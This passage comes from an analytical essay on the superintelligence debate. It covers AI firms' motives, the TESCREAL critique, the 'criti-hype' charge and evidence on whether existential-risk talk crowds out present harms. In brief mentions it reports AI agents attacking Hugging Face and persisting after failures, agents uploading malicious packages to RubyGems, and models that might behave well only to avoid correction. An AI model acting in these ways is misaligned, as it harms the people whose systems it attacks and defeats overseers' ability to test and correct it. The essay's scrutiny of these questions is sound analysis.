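In his essay, Wang calls on the industry to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he doesn't say whether Meta is on it. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang offered neither to slow Meta down nor to have the government do it. Meta could meet Zuckerberg's request and still speed up, because when a stock of chips grows fast, a small share of it can be more chips than a large share of the previous year's stock.

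### Belief, money or both

People explain this conduct by saying that the companies' leaders may sincerely believe what they say about superintelligence, may be following their commercial interest, or both. The first two explanations lead to different predictions.

| What happened | If only belief mattered | If only money mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Altman wrote about the danger before they had products to sell | Expected | Surprising |
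| Altman gave the same reasons in private emails as in public | Expected | Surprising |
| OpenAI opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 | Surprising | Expected |
| Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Possible, if being first matters most | Expected |
| Pauses lasted days or weeks, and most products still shipped | Possible | Expected |
| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Expected | Possible, if the model might harm customers |
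| Amodei asked for a law that could block his own models | Expected | Possible, if it would hurt competitors more |

The early statements are the hardest to explain by money alone. Legg had nothing to gain in 2011 from telling a small forum that his company's goal might be the greatest risk of the century. Altman made the same case in an email he didn't expect anyone else to read, which doesn't fit some people's suspicion that the warnings are marketing. Coxon's resignation shows that at least some of the staff's fear is real.

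Belief alone explains the later conduct less well. Someone who thought his company had a substantial chance of helping to kill everyone, and whose only concern was to prevent it, would probably not settle for a six-week delay. He might still think a longer delay would only hand the lead to someone worse. That argument is consistent, but it can excuse almost anything, and acting on it is also the most profitable choice.

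The combined explanation is the strongest. It predicts that companies will restrain themselves until they risk losing their place at the front, and will accept more restraint if competitors must accept it too. Anthropic did this when it chose 14 days for itself and proposed 60 to 90 for everyone. The mechanism is also plausible and doesn't require anyone to lie. Researchers who decide that the risk is too high leave, as Coxon did, and investors fund companies that build, so the people who remain in charge tend to be those who sincerely believe that building is right. A passage that White reposts in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* similarly argues that Anthropic's safety justifications work because the company truly believes them and doesn't experience them as justifications, and that this belief excuses one decision after another.

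The explanation that both belief and money drive AI companies can be stretched to fit any evidence, but some events would count against it. If a leading company stopped training for a year while its competitors continued, that would suggest belief mattered more than money. The opposite would be true if the companies worked to defeat a law that bound all of them equally. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. A long extension could cost its shareholders money, especially if OpenAI or Meta released a better model in the meantime.

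## Whether singularitarianism is a religion or an ideology

Yudkowsky meant his principle of Ultratechnology to keep mysticism out of singularitarianism, but critics have called it a religion. Since 2023, others have called it an ideology descended from eugenics. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, many left-wing writers called singularitarian warnings a sales pitch. A person can accept any one of these charges and reject the others.

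### "The rapture for nerds"

The description of the singularity as "the rapture for nerds" comes from Ken MacLeod's 1998 science-fiction novel *The Cassini Division*. It alludes to the belief, held by many evangelical Protestants, that Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. John Horgan repeated the joke in *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008). He called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and said that engineers should be working on problems such as poverty and climate change.

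In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compares the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He argues that both come from people who feel out of place in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and hope to live there in purified bodies. Ruby Thelot, in an essay for the Social Science Research Council, adds that both treat a time of upheaval as a necessary step towards paradise.

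The purified body is the closest parallel with religion. Kurzweil and Moravec both hope that minds will leave biology behind. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Émile Torres compares resurrection to cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom has signed up for cryonics, and Altman joined the waiting list of a company that wants to preserve brains for uploading. But Hinton and a senator who wants to ban superintelligence both expect it without any such hope.

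The upheaval fits less well. In an apocalypse, disaster leads to paradise, at least for the faithful, but in Yudkowsky's present view everyone dies and nothing good follows. The rapture fits worst, because it separates the saved from the rest, whereas the *Principles* say that anyone who hopes to escape and leave humanity behind is not a Singularitarian.

People who believe in a religious apocalypse trust God to bring it about. Kurzweil shows a similar confidence when he treats the singularity as inevitable, though he answers such comparisons by saying that he is following data on computing. Torres goes further and says that transhumanists who found no God decided to build one. A superintelligence would resemble a god in its power, but alignment researchers want to be able to test it, correct it and switch it off, whereas religious believers don't usually try to control their god.

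The anthropologist Beth Singler, who has done fieldwork on religion and AI, studies how believers behave. In 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for years. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), Singler compares the idea to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists. She treats it as "implicit religion", a religious pattern among people who think of themselves as secular. The resemblance is real, and the idea frightened some readers, but Yudkowsky later said he hadn't believed the argument, and an idea of future punishment can arise in a community without becoming part of its doctrine.

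### Whether believers accept evidence

A forecast can resemble a religious apocalypse and still be a forecast if the people who make it abandon it when the evidence goes against them. Some singularitarians have given up a good deal of what they believed. Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* describes the young Yudkowsky as "on the side of the machines", and he now campaigns against them. The AI Futures Project has moved its predicted dates back and then forward again. MIRI announced that its main research programme had largely failed.

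Kurzweil, however, has predicted for two decades that the singularity will come in 2045. Yudkowsky has reversed other views, but he has held throughout that superintelligence is possible and matters more than anything else.

Pessimists also treat bad behaviour by an AI system as a warning but give little weight to good behaviour, because a dangerous system might behave well to avoid correction. This can be reasonable, even though it looks like a belief that nothing can refute, as long as good behaviour counts for something. Someone whose estimate of the danger rises after a failed test but never falls after any number of passes is no longer weighing evidence. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or deceptive, and expects a safe one to pass a test 90 per cent of the time and a deceptive one 80 per cent. A pass should lower their estimate of the chance of deception from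 50 to 47 per cent, and a failure should raise it to 67 per cent.

In Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan gives a different reply to the charge of religion. Atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and Brennan sees nothing sinister in that. This answers Torres's remark that transhumanists wanted a substitute for faith, but not Geraci's comparison, which concerns what they expect to happen. That comparison describes Kurzweil quite accurately but applies much less to someone who has read the METR figures and is worried.

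### Seven ideologies in one word

Torres coined "TESCREAL" while working with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, partly because early drafts of their paper were full of long words ending in "-ism". They published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. The acronym lists seven movements roughly in the order they appeared.

| Part | Main idea | Torres's reason for including it |
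|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become "posthuman" | It is the backbone of the others |
| Extropianism | Perpetual progress and self-transformation | It was the first organised transhumanist movement |
| Singularitarianism | The singularity will bring abundance and a posthuman future | Yudkowsky and Kurzweil came to it through the Extropians |
| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Humans will merge with machines and spread through the universe | Its founder, Ben Goertzel, popularised the term "AGI" |
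| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better | Yudkowsky founded it, and effective altruism drew on it |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good | Longtermism grew up inside it |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter enormously | It makes safe AGI a moral priority |

The overlap between these movements is easy to confirm, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom have both belonged to most of them. It is harder to say who else counts as a "TESCREAList". Truthdig's article first defines the term as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone linked to more than one part of it. Under the second definition, a doctor who gives to malaria charities and reads LessWrong qualifies. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres's later defence, would exclude her by adding the requirement that a TESCREAList believe we ought to create a posthuman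 species. This is the best of the three definitions because it specifies a belief. But Torres also says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and supports this with quotations from prominent people rather than a survey. Globaia, which publishes a guide to the paper's definitions, cautions that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

Brennan's main objection is that Torres confuses what people believe with the assumptions behind their arguments. Brennan accepts that TESCREAL can be a useful label for outsiders, just as "liberal democracy" would be useful to a medieval peasant who noticed that Republicans and Democrats both take voting for granted. But an effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies. The left-wing futurists James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who discussed the acronym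 on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), have gone further and called the thesis a conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies. That is too harsh, since Gebru and Torres name real people with documented ties, and their argument doesn't require a conspiracy.

### The descent from eugenics

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute DAIR, the goal of AGI has roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build it.

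The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises Gebru and Torres's history of eugenics as two waves. In the first, eugenicists tried to control who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people within a single generation. Its supporters say they have nothing to do with the older prejudices, but Gebru and Torres doubt this. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two periods. He promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

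Huxley's career alone shows little, since a eugenicist's other ideas need not be racist. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were committed eugenicists, but that doesn't make the correlation coefficient racist. Torres therefore needs evidence that eugenic attitudes survived, and some of it is troubling. In the 1990s Bostrom wrote on an Extropian mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He repudiated the email in 2023, but Torres says he never withdrew the claim about intelligence. Bostrom has also listed the possibility that clever people will have too few children as an existential risk.

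This is evidence about Bostrom and perhaps about some of the people around him. It doesn't show that such attitudes are common among the thousands of engineers who build AI, or that they explain the harm AI systems do to minorities. A system trained on biased records will discriminate whatever its makers think about posthumans. Building AGI also differs from eugenics in that it doesn't select which people are born.

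### Whether the bundle drives the pursuit of AGI

Torres accepts that Google and Microsoft want profit, but calls the seven ideologies "no less integral" to the race. The philosopher Seth Lazar called this thesis polemical and said that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres later made a stronger claim, that nobody can fully explain the race without mentioning all seven, and challenged Lazar to try.

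Torres is right about DeepMind and OpenAI, where money and people from the singularity movement made a difference. But cosmism is easy to leave out of the explanation. Goertzel helped to popularise the term "AGI", which his employee Shane Legg had suggested to him, but neither fact depends on Goertzel's hopes for the cosmos. Lazar's other strands matter too. The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 already wanted machines that could think, decades before anyone called himself an Extropian. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, also aims at AGI. Torres could say that it is copying the Americans, but competition would explain that without any of the seven ideologies.

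Another difficulty with the TESCREAL label is that some of the people it covers oppose building AGI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who once put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, considers speeding up AI a moral duty, while Yudkowsky wants an international halt. Torres answers that they disagree only about timing and safety, because both want posthumans to spread among the stars. That may be true of the two men, but governments have to decide whether superintelligence should be built now, and the label doesn't predict which side someone will take on that question. According to Brennan, Torres supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research, which is closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Andreessen's.

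Torres worries most that longtermist arithmetic could be used to justify almost any crime. Bostrom has suggested that the future could contain 10^58 digital people. Reducing the risk of extinction by one chance in 10^40 would then save an expected 10^18 lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive. Torres quotes Yudkowsky, who was asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI and answered that enough should survive to rebuild and perhaps reach the stars.

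Brennan replies that philosophers treat calculations like Bostrom's as paradoxes to solve, not as instructions, and that people who worry about AI think the danger is large and close. The arithmetic supports Brennan. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade, the expected toll is about 800 million people now alive, which is reason to care without counting digital descendants. The disagreement is then about whether 10 per cent is close to right. Yudkowsky's answer still shows what a person may be willing to accept once he is certain that the alternative is extinction.

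Gebru and Torres end their paper by urging researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which they can test for safety, rather than a presumably all-knowing system. This is sensible engineering advice whether or not their historical account is correct.

### Doom as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". He mainly meant outside critics who believed companies' boasts and turned them into warnings. For example, if an advertising company claims that it can change anyone's mind, a critic who warns of mind control is repeating the company's sales pitch.

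In September 2026 critics applied the word to people inside the companies. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the British socialist Richard Seymour argues that a technology powerful enough to kill everyone also sounds worth an enormous investment. He accepts that Coxon and his colleague Evan Hubinger are sincere, but thinks they are confused about goals. In his view, a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He says that researchers who describe its regular behaviour as a "goal" then wrongly treat that goal as a cause that can produce further goals, such as survival.

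This argument is about AI and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It proves less than Seymour thinks, because the danger comes from the behaviour, whatever we call it. A thermostat does nothing when somebody unplugs it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for other ways in when one failed.

The linguist Emily Bender had made the point about advertising in 2023, when she wrote that talk of a takeover makes the software seem "magically" powerful. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can't do anything about the problem as long as less careful carmakers exist. The comparison shows how odd the companies' position is, but it works against the idea that the warnings are advertising. Ford would gain nothing from the announcement,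 because a risk of fire doesn't make a truck better, and most people would conclude that somebody should stop Ford from selling the trucks.

The day after Seymour's article, Jacobin published a reply, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026). Phillips grants that earlier alarms, such as those over nanotechnology and the Large Hadron Collider, came to nothing, but he points out that the wolf does come in the story of the boy who cried wolf. Many of those who warn about AI don't profit from it. They include independent academics and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, although Bailey's warning was about the banking system, not extinction. Phillips also reports a better question from the left-wing publisher Nathan Robinson, who asked by what mechanism AI would kill everyone. People who predict extinction ought to answer that question with evidence.

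The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* argues that events don't fit well with the theory that AI companies' warnings are marketing. An employee who attacks his company as he leaves is unlikely to be advertising it. Outside investigators, not the companies, uncovered many of the year's hacking incidents. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a shared code library, and OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". A company trying to advertise how dangerous its models were would be unlikely to say that. The public hasn't been won over either. In a Pew poll The Nation cites, the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026.

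Investors may react differently from the public, and Anthropic's record share sale in November shows at least that talk of extinction didn't scare them off. The sale doesn't show whether the talk helped, because the company's revenue was also growing very fast. A sincere warning can still work as an advertisement, so the two sides' claims are partly compatible. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) points out that exaggeration can do harm whatever the motive, because people who overestimate AI's abilities are more likely to trust it when it is wrong.

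Critics can also underrate AI. In February, Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complained that left-wing publications treated the question of AI's abilities as settled, and quoted the writer Cory Doctorow's description of AI as "just a word guessing program". Nine months later, such a program helped a mathematician prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Doctorow's description may still be accurate, but it was not a good guide to what the program could do.

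### What the origin of a belief can show

C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for explaining why someone holds a mistaken belief before showing that it is mistaken. A reader of Freddie deBoer's newsletter, who agreed with most of his scepticism about AI, raised this objection to his psychological explanation. Some people may well long for AI to rescue them from a dull life, but that isn't evidence about what AI will do. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also traces the critics' talk of millenarianism to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century. If a religious ancestry refuted singularitarians, it would refute their critics too.

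The origin of a belief matters when we have to take someone's word for it. Whether Chalmers wants to live forever doesn't matter, because anyone can check the steps of his argument. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the evidence about bottlenecks that the company removed from METR's report, so readers have to decide whom to trust. They can reasonably ask what those people stand to gain and which beliefs their colleagues would punish them for dropping.

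Bender asks who counts as an expert. Prospect notes that the alarm in September began with the posts of a 27-year-old junior researcher, and that most journalists assumed the people who make AI must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 per cent risk of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow." Bender complains that the press treats people in the industry as authorities, whether they are enthusiastic or terrified, and labels everyone else "sceptics".

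She has a point. Coxon and Hubinger know how frontier models behave, partly from information that isn't public. But an estimate of the chance of extinction also depends on how hard it is to make a pathogen, how quickly governments react, and whether machines could run a power grid without people. Microbiologists, civil servants and engineers know more about these things than machine-learning researchers do. The same limit applies to Bender. A linguist can say a great deal about whether a model understands language, but can't infer from that whether it can break into a server.

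The social criticism is most useful for identifying which futures people treat as inevitable. Prospect describes a story in which technical progress is practically a law of nature. In *The inevitability fetish*, jodi7768 argues that technology billionaires need this story to raise money. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), Doctorow also disputes that AI is bound to dominate. The claim that someone will build superintelligence anyway helps to make itself true, because investors who believe it pay for more chips and companies that believe it see no reason to stop.

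The claim might still be correct. Human reproductive cloning has looked feasible since scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but many countries ban it and nobody is known to have done it, so people can decline to use a technology. However, cloning a person would bring little profit and no military advantage, while superintelligence could bring both. A ban on superintelligence would therefore be much harder to maintain, but that is a practical difficulty that governments can study and try to reduce.

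Torres and Brennan agree on little, but both think too few people have a say about superintelligence. Torres describes an imaginary Silicon Valley party where the guests argue all night about whether machines should replace humans or merge with them, and none of them proposes a future without superintelligence. Brennan would like to hear more from people who didn't read science fiction obsessively at sixteen.

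## Whether attention to superintelligence displaces attention to present harms

Many critics who call singularitarianism a religion or a sales pitch also say that talk of superintelligence draws attention, money and political effort away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and fraud. Economists call this kind of displacement "crowding out". This criticism could be right even if superintelligence is possible, because a real danger can still get more than its fair share of attention.

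### The complaint since 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Within days, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, published a reply through DAIR (2023). They objected that the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, synthetic media that reproduce prejudice, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that describing software as a mind shifts the blame from the companies that build it to the software itself. They wanted laws that require companies to disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products produce.

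*Nature* made the same complaint in a June editorial, excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, and explained how the displacement might work. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The idea also allows a narrow group of executives and technologists to dominate the debate. Later that year, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender cited wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination as examples of neglected harms.

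The charge returned in September 2026, when Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that it doesn't matter whether the executives believe their warnings, because talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious, since people across the political spectrum were beginning to oppose data centres and AI in classrooms.

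An opinion piece in Truthout that autumn argued that widespread panic over AI had led to very little legislation, and that the real threat is the spread of ordinary software that companies wrongly sell as intelligent. But it attributed Congress's inaction to fear of losing to China and a general dislike of regulation, quoting Representative Chip Roy, who said, "I don't want to regulate anything". That explanation undermines the claim that attention to superintelligence crowds out attention to present harms, because a congressman with Roy's view would have been unlikely to vote for a law against biased software even if nobody had mentioned superintelligence.

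### What would have happened otherwise

Swoboda and colleagues turned these complaints into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves;
- it lets AI companies frame the public discussion around future risks;
- it leads politicians to write bills about AI that doesn't exist yet.

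The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from present harms. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

Both premises are about causes, so to test them we would have to compare our world with one in which AI has the same abilities but people talk less about superintelligence. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, just as the warnings became famous. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings caused the rise. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success both attracted investors and alarmed people. Swoboda and colleagues add that executives also dominated the debates about tobacco and energy, but played the risks down.

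Their case against the third effect is weaker. They cite whistleblowers who complained in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators, and infer that the company wanted less talk about every kind of harm. But a company can hide immediate dangers while talking freely about distant ones, as the critics suspect.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported", though they concede some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms may want developers to remove prejudice and abuse from training data, while someone worried about an AI takeover may think this does nothing to prevent one. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. Readers can check the paper's reasoning, but its evidence about laws stops in 2024.

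Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the share of attention that present harms receive with the amount. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI one year and 300 the next, and its articles on present harms rise from 60 to 120. Their number doubles, but their share falls from 60 to 40 per cent. A critic will quote the share and a defender the number, but neither figure shows whether interest in superintelligence displaced coverage of present harms. That depends on how many articles on present harms the newspaper would have published without the excitement about superintelligence. If it would have published 150, the excitement displaced 30, and if it would have published 80, the excitement led to 40 more.

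Attention to superintelligence is more likely to crowd out attention to present harms where the total attention given to AI can't grow. A newspaper can make room for more AI stories by printing fewer on other subjects. But a parliamentary committee with time for only ten hearings on AI has one fewer for other AI issues each time it holds one on superintelligence.

### Public concern

The best experiments on the subject concern ordinary people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Most were American, and 1,500 were British. One group saw five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw headlines about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group saw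 none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the groups' reactions.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effects of the existential headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses.

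| What participants rated | Scale | First test | Repeat in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* (Study 1) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The headlines about extinction made people take extinction more seriously but didn't consistently make them take immediate harms less seriously. In the first study, the headlines made people take those harms more seriously. In every group of the third study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

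The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that supports the critics. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it didn't reappear in Study 3, which had more participants. Study 3 has a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so its result is compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a small effect.

However, the experiment measured concern, which isn't scarce. A participant can give the highest rating to both extinction and deepfakes, while an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. The participants also saw five headlines in one sitting, which can't reproduce the effect of months of coverage. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement,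 Hoes made the more careful claim that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Google search data cited by Swoboda and colleagues show a similar pattern, with interest in AI ethics and related harms holding steady or growing after the warnings of 2023. Because people have limited time to search, search volume is closer to a measure of attention than survey ratings are, but it also rises whenever AI in general is in the news.

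Talk of extinction may not even hold the public's attention well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that it hasn't produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't see how the danger relates to their own lives. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. Trippenbach and several co-authors work for groups that want the public to push for AI regulation, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work.

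If they are right, the risk of extinction draws little public attention away from present harms. But their result also suggests that campaigners who spent years warning about extinction could perhaps have won more support, even for rules on superintelligence, by talking about chatbots that harm teenagers.

### Press coverage

The critics are right that industry has an outsized voice in the press, but that was true before the warnings. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study appeared more than four years before the open letter on a pause, so the second effect in the argument, industry's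 dominance of the news, probably has an older cause.

After ChatGPT appeared, J. Roe and M. Perkins analysed how British headlines described AI. Hoes and Gilardi cite their work as evidence that alarmist coverage often deals with existential themes. That supports part of the charge, since superintelligence clearly gets press coverage. But neither study counts articles about present harms before and after a surge of warnings, so neither can show whether the number of such articles fell or only their share of AI coverage.

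Some articles on present harms were written only because of warnings about human extinction. Lennard wrote about data centres and AI weapons in September 2026 because three executives had just talked about the end of humanity, and Hanna and Bender were also responding to what they called "end-of-humanity hype". Such articles add to the coverage of present harms, although they use part of their space to argue about extinction.

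Articles about superintelligence have also become harder to count. In September President Trump told the United Nations that official American documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* remarks that he seemed unaware that the term already had a specific meaning. A researcher who searches the news for "super intelligence" will now find stories about ordinary software, and will overestimate how much attention superintelligence gets.

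### Research money and people

The researcher Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased AI, warned in 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts "the flow of valuable resources". Her own organisation's funding grew that year. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave it $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction warnings, the foundation gave it $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's annual support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000.

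On 1 November 2023, the day a British government summit on AI safety opened, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI work, including work on present harms. In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to make AI serve people and communities. These figures rule out a collapse in funding, though they don't show what the foundations would have given if nobody had talked about superintelligence. Some of the money may be a reaction against warnings about superintelligence.

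Research on superintelligence was funded largely by different donors from those who funded work on present harms. Open Philanthropy, which funded AI safety, also funded malaria prevention, pandemic preparedness and farm animal welfare. A dollar it moved to AI safety would probably otherwise have gone to one of those causes rather than to an institute that studies biased software. The shift still leaves some people worse off, but they are people with malaria rather than people harmed by biased software.

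Technology companies have cut both work on present harms and work on superintelligence. Twitter broke up its AI ethics team in November 2022, and Microsoft dissolved one of its ethics teams early the next year. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in 2024. If concern about superintelligence had been drawing staff away from ethics, one would expect OpenAI to have kept that team. Pressure to cut costs and release products explains all three decisions better.

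The critics' best example is the AI Safety Institute, which the British government set up after its 2023 summit. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so that it could concentrate on the most serious risks. The institute had a limited staff, and it did drop a present harm to study larger dangers. But the government also gave it a new team on criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse, which are present harms too. The institute therefore exchanged some present harms for others, and the government's wish to present AI as a matter of national security probably mattered as much as any fear of superintelligence.

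AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for *Mind the Gap!* (2025). More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and about 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two. This is evidence that the fields are separate, but not that one displaces the other, since two groups that never write together can both grow. Separation does make duplicated work more likely, and it leaves each group to learn about the other mainly through public quarrels.

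### What the laws cover

If lawmakers had been focused on superintelligence, recent AI laws should mostly address extreme risks. The table lists some of the best-known of these laws in the form legislators passed.

| Law | Present harms | Extreme risks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Bans some uses and regulates AI in hiring, credit and policing | Extra duties for the most powerful general models |
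| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Discrimination in decisions on jobs, loans and housing | None |
| Take It Down Act (US, 2025) | Sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes | None |
| California SB 243 (2025) | Chatbots that act as companions, with rules on suicide and self-harm | None |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025) | AI built to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully | None |
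| California SB 53 (2025) | Little | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Little | Safety plans and incident reports |

This is a selection, but a full list would lean further towards present harms. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about a hundred AI measures that American states adopted in 2025, and very few were about catastrophe. The order of events in California doesn't suggest that concern about catastrophe crowded out present harms either. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones could do as much damage.

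The European Union looks at first like a better example for the critics, because it delayed protections against present harms while keeping its rules on extreme risks on schedule. Its rules for general-purpose models, including the extra duties for the most powerful ones, began to apply in August 2025. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, were due to begin a year later. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

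The delay had little to do with superintelligence. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, and several governments hadn't appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Businesses also complained about the cost. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered the general-purpose rules. Those rules weren't delayed, partly because they relied on a code of practice, which experts had finished that month, rather than on the standards. The law that introduced the delay also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

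Displacement may be more likely at summits, because their agendas are short. At the British summit in 2023, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects linked to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally focus on global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. That is a reasonable defence, but biased or deceptive software is also a global problem when American companies sell it worldwide.

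The critics and the people who fear superintelligence also share an opponent in the Trump administration, which has opposed most regulation of AI. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he criticised Colorado's law on discrimination by name in the order. A later order rules out compulsory licences for new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both policies apply regardless of which kind of harm a law is meant to prevent.

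### The Sanders–Casar proposal

The most ambitious American bill against superintelligence comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career on wages, health care and corporate power, and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They belong to the part of the American left that campaigns most about present harms, which suggests that fear of superintelligence does not push those harms aside.

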